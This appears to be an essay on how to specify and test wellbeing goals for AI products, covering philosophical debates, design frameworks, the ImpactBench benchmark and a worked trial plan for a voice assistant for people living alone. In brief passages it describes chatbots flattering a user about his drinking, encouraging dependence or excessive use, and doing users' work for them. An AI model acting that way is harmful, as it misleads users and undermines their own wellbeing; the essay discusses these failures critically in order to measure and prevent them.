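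Besser's review, *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, retells that book's example of a pregnant woman called Masha. If a stranger sees her slip on an icy pavement and asks whether she is all right, the stranger wants to know if she is hurt. A close friend who asks the same question wants to know how she is coping with an insecure job, and a social worker wants to know whether she can support a child. The right standard for judging her wellbeing depends on what kind of person she is, who is asking, and what the asker could do for her. On this view, an old friend should judge the widower's wellbeing by a richer standard than the makers of a voice assistant should, because their product can change only a small part of his life.

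### If every context has its own standard

In *Against Contextualism about Prudential Discourse*, Guy Fletcher objects to this kind of view because, if "wellbeing" means different things in different contexts, people who seem to disagree about it may be talking past each other. Östlund (2024), in *Well-Being Contextualism and Capabilities*, gives the example of a pleasant but addictive substance. One official would promote it because it feels good, and another would ban it to protect people's health. If each has a separate standard of what is good for people, they are not contradicting each other, and they have no common measure for deciding which policy is better. Fletcher's alternative is that they are concerned with two aspects of the same thing.

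Alexandrova and Mitchell replied in 2021 that if a general concept of wellbeing exists, it is too thin to use until someone specifies what doing well involves. They saw little difference between their view and a sufficiently nuanced objective list. Östlund does not think this similarity is enough, because their view allows two standards to have nothing in common, whereas Fletcher's aspects all belong to one list. He points out that hedonists and desire theorists don't share a description of wellbeing either. They can disagree because they share the aim of finding out what makes things good for a person, and people who want a suitable standard for each context also share an aim.

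In *On the Science of Wellbeing*, an interview with 3:16, Alexandrova concedes that a master theory might exist and that her biggest challenge is to say what holds the various concepts together, though the question no longer preoccupies her. Designers can mostly ignore it too, since an app for teenagers and an app for carers can have different standards as long as nobody uses their scores to rank them. But a product that affects both the widower's comfort and his health needs a single rule for weighing one against the other.

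A company could also choose whichever standard makes its product look best. As a safeguard, Besser reports, Alexandrova proposes that researchers state the value judgements in their measures, check whether they are controversial and, if so, consult the people concerned. Alexandrova and Fabian took this approach with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to develop a concept of thriving for people in sudden financial hardship. But people's answers may reflect adaptive preferences, which form when people adjust their wants to the options they have. Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, argues against relying on pluralism and procedure, and starts instead from capabilities, the things people are able to do and be. Designers could combine the two approaches by finding out what options people have as well as what they ask for.

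### Eight things to state

A welfare goal that outsiders can check has to state at least eight things. Leaving out any of them allows a particular kind of failure.

1. Whose wellbeing counts, including people who never use the product and people who leave. Otherwise, a call centre can raise its average by dismissing its unhappiest agent.
2. Which construct the system should change, and why it suits these people. Mood, loneliness and life satisfaction can move separately.
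3. Over what period. If only tonight counts, telling the widower jokes is better than persuading him to phone his daughter.
4. Which indicators stand in for the construct, and what evidence shows that they work for these people. Alexandrova complains that psychologists often treat this as a purely statistical matter, so the evidence should include a reason to think that the indicator reflects the right idea of wellbeing.
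5. What shape the target has. A designer who does not specify a threshold or a range will probably end up with a maximum.
6. Which limits the system may not trade away.
7. Who can change the goal or stop the system.
8. Which later outcome would show that the system had failed.

The sixth item is necessary because a weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one thing pay for any loss in another. If a point of mood has a weight of 1 and an hour with friends has a weight of 2, six extra points of mood make up for three lost hours. Ruan and colleagues call for *non-compensatory* safeguards, which no gain elsewhere can outweigh. If $F$ is the benefit that a policy $\pi$ produces and $g_j$ is its effect on the $j$th protected interest, the system should solve

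$$\max_\pi F(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(\pi)\ge \ell_j\ \text{ for every } j,$$

where $\ell_j$ is the lowest acceptable value.

Developers have to settle the eighth item before they see any results. If they test a useless product on eight unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect is $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%.

### What existing proposals contain

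IEEE 7010 (2020) is a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human wellbeing. IEEE 7014 (2024) is a standard on the ethics of emulated empathy, which is software's imitation of an empathic response. Both apply to many kinds of product, so developers still have to choose which outcome to measure and how large a change matters for their own product. A system could also imitate empathy honestly without making anyone better off.

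*How can A/IS creators influence A/IS goals to ensure well-being*, earlier guidance that mentions the 7010 project, gives more detail about the general approach. It recommends adding measures of wellbeing to a system's other objectives, so that a teaching program might be designed to improve pupils' social and emotional learning as well as their results. It also suggests letting people limit their use of a product that leaves them stressed or isolated for long periods, which partly covers the seventh item. But it proposes weighting and combining the objectives, which allows the trade-offs that the sixth item is meant to prevent. It also overestimates the benefits of sharing data between robots. It predicts that once an action proves useful for one Pepper, a humanoid robot, all the others will benefit, but a joke that helps one owner may annoy another.

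METUX defines the construct more specifically. In *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) ask designers to support the three needs of self-determination theory: autonomy, competence and relatedness. They ask designers to check whether these needs are met at five levels, which are when people adopt a product, use its interface, carry out a task with it, and pursue the wider activity it supports, and in their lives overall. A sixth level, society, includes people who don't use the product. Comparing the levels helps designers detect a product that satisfies a need on the screen but frustrates it in the rest of life, a pattern that Peters and colleagues associate with addiction.

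They also claim that the three needs are always safe targets, because nobody can feel too competent or too connected. This is doubtful, because a chatbot that flatters a man about his drinking may make him feel more competent than he is, and he would be better off with less of that feeling. The needs may be good constructs, but a system that maximises users' reports of having them met still requires limits. METUX is a general model, so it also leaves the designer to decide when to follow up and what counts as failure.

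van der Maden (2024), in *Designing Positive AI*, comes closest to putting Alexandrova's advice into practice. His method has five phases: designers study wellbeing in a particular setting, turn it into measures, design a change, test it, and start again. He developed it partly through My Wellness Check, a two-year project at Delft University of Technology during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 20,311 people took part. Students and staff helped to design the questionnaire. In a comparison involving 1,719 people, it did better than both a globally validated instrument and one designed for the same domain.

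Three student projects later applied the method to dating, nutrition and music streaming. Experts judged the designs on their quality, feasibility and potential to improve wellbeing, but their judgements can't replace following users. Van der Maden acknowledges that no company had implemented the method. The method's final phase, which revisits the model of wellbeing, also creates a problem for the eighth item, because designers who can redefine wellbeing after a disappointing result never have to count it as a failure. They could avoid this by keeping the definition fixed until each trial ends.

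Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider of large language models should offer at least one opt-in mode designed for long-term wellbeing. They organise the design around three decisions: the period over which the provider measures wellbeing ("When"), whose interests count ("Who"), and the assistant's role ("How"). Users could choose a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them, and could overrule the assistant or switch at any time. Providers would follow up with willing users days or weeks later, disclose what each mode optimises, and repeat their tests after major updates.

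This proposal covers more of the list than the others, but it deliberately avoids choosing a theory of wellbeing. It names the PERMA-Profiler and the Satisfaction With Life Scale as possible instruments without saying how much either score should change or what result should lead a provider to withdraw the mode. A company could therefore adopt the whole proposal, find that users were no better off after a year, and continue to sell the mode.

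In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, propose a research programme rather than a design. They argue that research on aligning AI with human interests has concentrated on preventing harm, and compare it to psychology before researchers began to study what makes lives go well. A system can avoid every known harm without benefiting anyone. They want AI to support flourishing as users and communities define it, and they distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that experts impose on them. This is a good answer to the seventh item. But because they leave the definition of flourishing open, someone else has to supply most of the other items before a developer can build or test anything.

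### What a flourishing benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. The Flourishing AI Benchmark covers seven dimensions of human flourishing. It scores a model's responses to single messages, some against known answers and others against written criteria.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, test longer conversations. They turned 26 sets of criteria, some from existing benchmarks and some from experts, into 809 behaviours. A model passes on 460 of these if it shows the behaviour, such as encouraging human relationships, and on the other 349 if it avoids the behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use.

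For each behaviour, a language model wrote three scenarios, and the researchers adapted each one for a teenager and an adult. Another language model then played the user for up to six turns, with instructions to provoke a failure, perhaps by pressing for a direct recommendation or mentioning a deadline. A third model judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models on 4,854 scenarios produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful ones 53.1% of the time. They did worst on learning, where they often did the user's work instead of helping the user do it.

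Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also compared the automated judge with human experts, whose majority verdict agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies that the judge and the experts would have agreed by chance about half the time. The judge therefore recognises the listed behaviours fairly well, but its agreement with experts does not show that those behaviours improve people's lives.

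The users in these tests were simulated, so the tests could not measure whether anyone became happier. A model passes if it encourages the widower to phone his daughter, whether or not a real widower would make the call or be glad that he had. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, people followed a chatbot's personal advice but showed no detectable gain in wellbeing weeks later. The pass rates also do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to cause failures. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves say that researchers must ultimately relate the models' behaviour to validated human outcomes.

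They publish the results as "AI nutrition labels". A food label gives the amount of salt in a soup, but learning what salt does to people requires studying those who eat it. Similarly, the benchmark measures how a model behaves, and learning how that behaviour affects users requires studying them. Developers can still use the benchmark before release to identify a model that encourages dependence, or after an update to check whether its behaviour has changed.

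### A voice assistant for people who live alone

Suppose a firm wants its voice assistant to "maximise the happiness of people living alone". Many people live alone contentedly, so the firm first has to decide whom it could help. It might choose those who want more companionship, and aim to reduce their loneliness, the felt gap between the companionship they have and what they want. An assistant could plausibly affect this by placing calls, finding a lunch club or reminding someone about choir practice. The choice also requires little agreement about theories of wellbeing, because loneliness is unpleasant, these people want less of it, and good relationships appear on most objective lists.

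The company should then ask people who live alone whether this is the right goal. If most said they just wanted the house to be less silent, how their evenings feel would be a better construct. If they agreed with the original choice, the specification might look like this.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Whose wellbeing | Adults who live alone, want more company and choose to take part. The friends and relatives they call also count. |
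| Construct | Loneliness |
| Period | Twelve months, with follow-ups after 1, 3, 6 and 12. The main result is at 6 months. |
| Indicators | The UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 items and gives scores from 20 to 80; a week's diary of time spent with other people; mood prompts at random times in the same week |
| Target | A loneliness score of 35 or lower, with no credit for going below 35 |
| Limits | No loss of more than an hour a week with other people, compared with a control group. The assistant may not claim to have feelings, discourage other company or pass on recordings. |
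| Control | Users can pause the assistant, change its goal or leave at any time. An independent committee can stop the trial. |
| Failure | At 6 months, the trial rules out a benefit of 2 points, or cannot rule out a breach of the time limit. |

The numbers are illustrative, and the company would have to justify its own. If $L$ is someone's loneliness score, the target is to raise

$$S=-\max(0,\;L-35).$$

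A fall from 52 to 44 counts as an improvement of 8, and a fall from 40 to 30 counts as 5. The company uses this score to judge the product and never gives it to the assistant as a reward. Day to day, the assistant does what users ask, and it gets no reward for keeping them talking.

Independent researchers should administer the questionnaire, because some people would give the assistant the answers they thought it wanted. Before the trial, the researchers would check that the scale works for these users, for instance by comparing each user's score with a close friend's report. They would also ask a sample of friends and relatives whether the extra calls had become a burden. The assistant could use tone of voice to judge when to stop talking, but mood estimates based on it would not count as evidence of success.

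Each user also needs a stopping rule. If someone's loneliness score rises 10 points above its starting level, or the diary shows that their time with other people has halved, the researchers repeat the measurement a week later in case it was a bad week. If the second result is similar, the researchers offer the person human help and the assistant no longer starts conversations. The researchers send the assistant only the instruction to stop, and it resumes only if the user asks. The assistant also stops making suggestions once someone's loneliness score has been 35 or lower at two follow-ups in a row, unless they want it to continue.

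To test the goal, the researchers could randomly assign 1,400 people either to the full assistant or to one that only plays music, sets timers and reads the news. This comparison separates the effect of the social features from that of having a new device. The researchers would follow everyone, including people who stopped using their assistant, and analyze them in their original groups.

If a quarter of the participants dropped out, 525 would remain in each group. Suppose $S$ has a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% interval around the estimated benefit would then extend on either side by

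$$1.96\times10\sqrt{\frac{2}{525}}\approx1.2$$

points. An estimated benefit above 1.2 points would be evidence that the features helped, though perhaps by less than 2 points. An estimate below 0.8 would rule out a 2-point benefit and refute the company's claim. Anything in between would be inconclusive. If the features had no effect, the trial would have about a 90% chance of refuting the claim, and if they really produced a 2-point benefit, it would have about a 90% chance of detecting one.

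Under the time limit, the company must show that its product does not reduce people's weekly time with others by an hour or more. If that time has a standard deviation of 5 hours, the interval extends about 0.6 hours on either side of the estimated change. The product passes only if the interval excludes such a loss. The committee would check both results at three months and stop the trial early if there was strong evidence of harm. If a benefit at six months had disappeared by twelve, the company could claim only a temporary effect.

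A local council considering the assistant would want a third group, whose members received a weekly phone call from a volunteer. Ruan and colleagues propose a measure called *Return on Flourishing* for such comparisons. It weighs the difference a product makes to people's lives against its costs, its risks and what the same resources could have achieved elsewhere. They say it is not ready to serve as a reward for an AI system, but a council could still use the idea to see whether the volunteers did as much good for less money.

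### Cost, delay and paternalism

Following 1,400 people for a year may cost more than a small developer can afford, which is a good reason to scale the evidence to the claim. The makers of a music player who promise only a more cheerful half-hour do not need such a trial, but a company that promises to reduce loneliness will need months to test its claim.

Delay is a harder problem, because the company may have replaced the language model inside the assistant by the time the twelve-month results arrive. Benchmarks can show whether the new model behaves differently in the same scenarios. If it does, the old trial is weaker evidence for the new product, and the company should run at least a shorter trial of the new version.

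Slow results also make training difficult. Anderson and colleagues suggest several signals, including features of individual replies that psychologists link to wellbeing and direct comparisons of how whole conversations turned out. Developers could also train a model to predict the eventual outcome $\Phi(s)$ from the state $s$ of an unfinished conversation, and use the prediction to give earlier feedback. One method changes the reward $r_t$ to

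$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

In the sum of discounted rewards, all the predictions cancel except the first, provided that $\Phi$ is zero once the conversation ends. Every policy that starts from the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy does not change. The system learns faster which conversations go well. But the original reward must already include the outcome that matters, so the method can't help a developer who has never followed up with users or who has chosen the wrong goal.

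Precise numbers may also give a false impression of knowledge. Alexandrova says that researchers doing ambitious work with wellbeing scores are sometimes "driving on an empty tank", because they cannot show that the steps on a scale are equal or that two people use it in the same way. The threshold of 35 is partly arbitrary, and so is the judgement that 2 points are worth having. But people can criticise and change a stated threshold, whereas a vague promise leaves an equally arbitrary choice hidden in the software. Alexandrova also thinks it is more realistic to measure specific aspects of wellbeing in specific circumstances than wellbeing in general, which favours measuring loneliness in this group over giving everyone a single happiness score.

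Any welfare goal can become paternalistic, and this one could turn into pressure to be sociable. Limiting it to people who have asked for more company removes much of the problem, but Anderson and colleagues accept that defaults and labels still steer people. For example, a mode called "wellbeing" may make the ordinary one sound unhealthy. Users should also be able to refuse the follow-ups without losing access to the assistant, even though this weakens the evidence.

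Anderson and colleagues defend going ahead by pointing out that developers without a long-term goal still optimise something, usually approval or continued use, and that this also affects people's lives without anyone checking the results. This is a good reply to critics who would leave current products as they are, but it does not oblige every developer to adopt a welfare goal. A company that cannot afford the trial could claim only that its assistant is pleasant company for an evening, and test that claim with a few weeks of random prompts.
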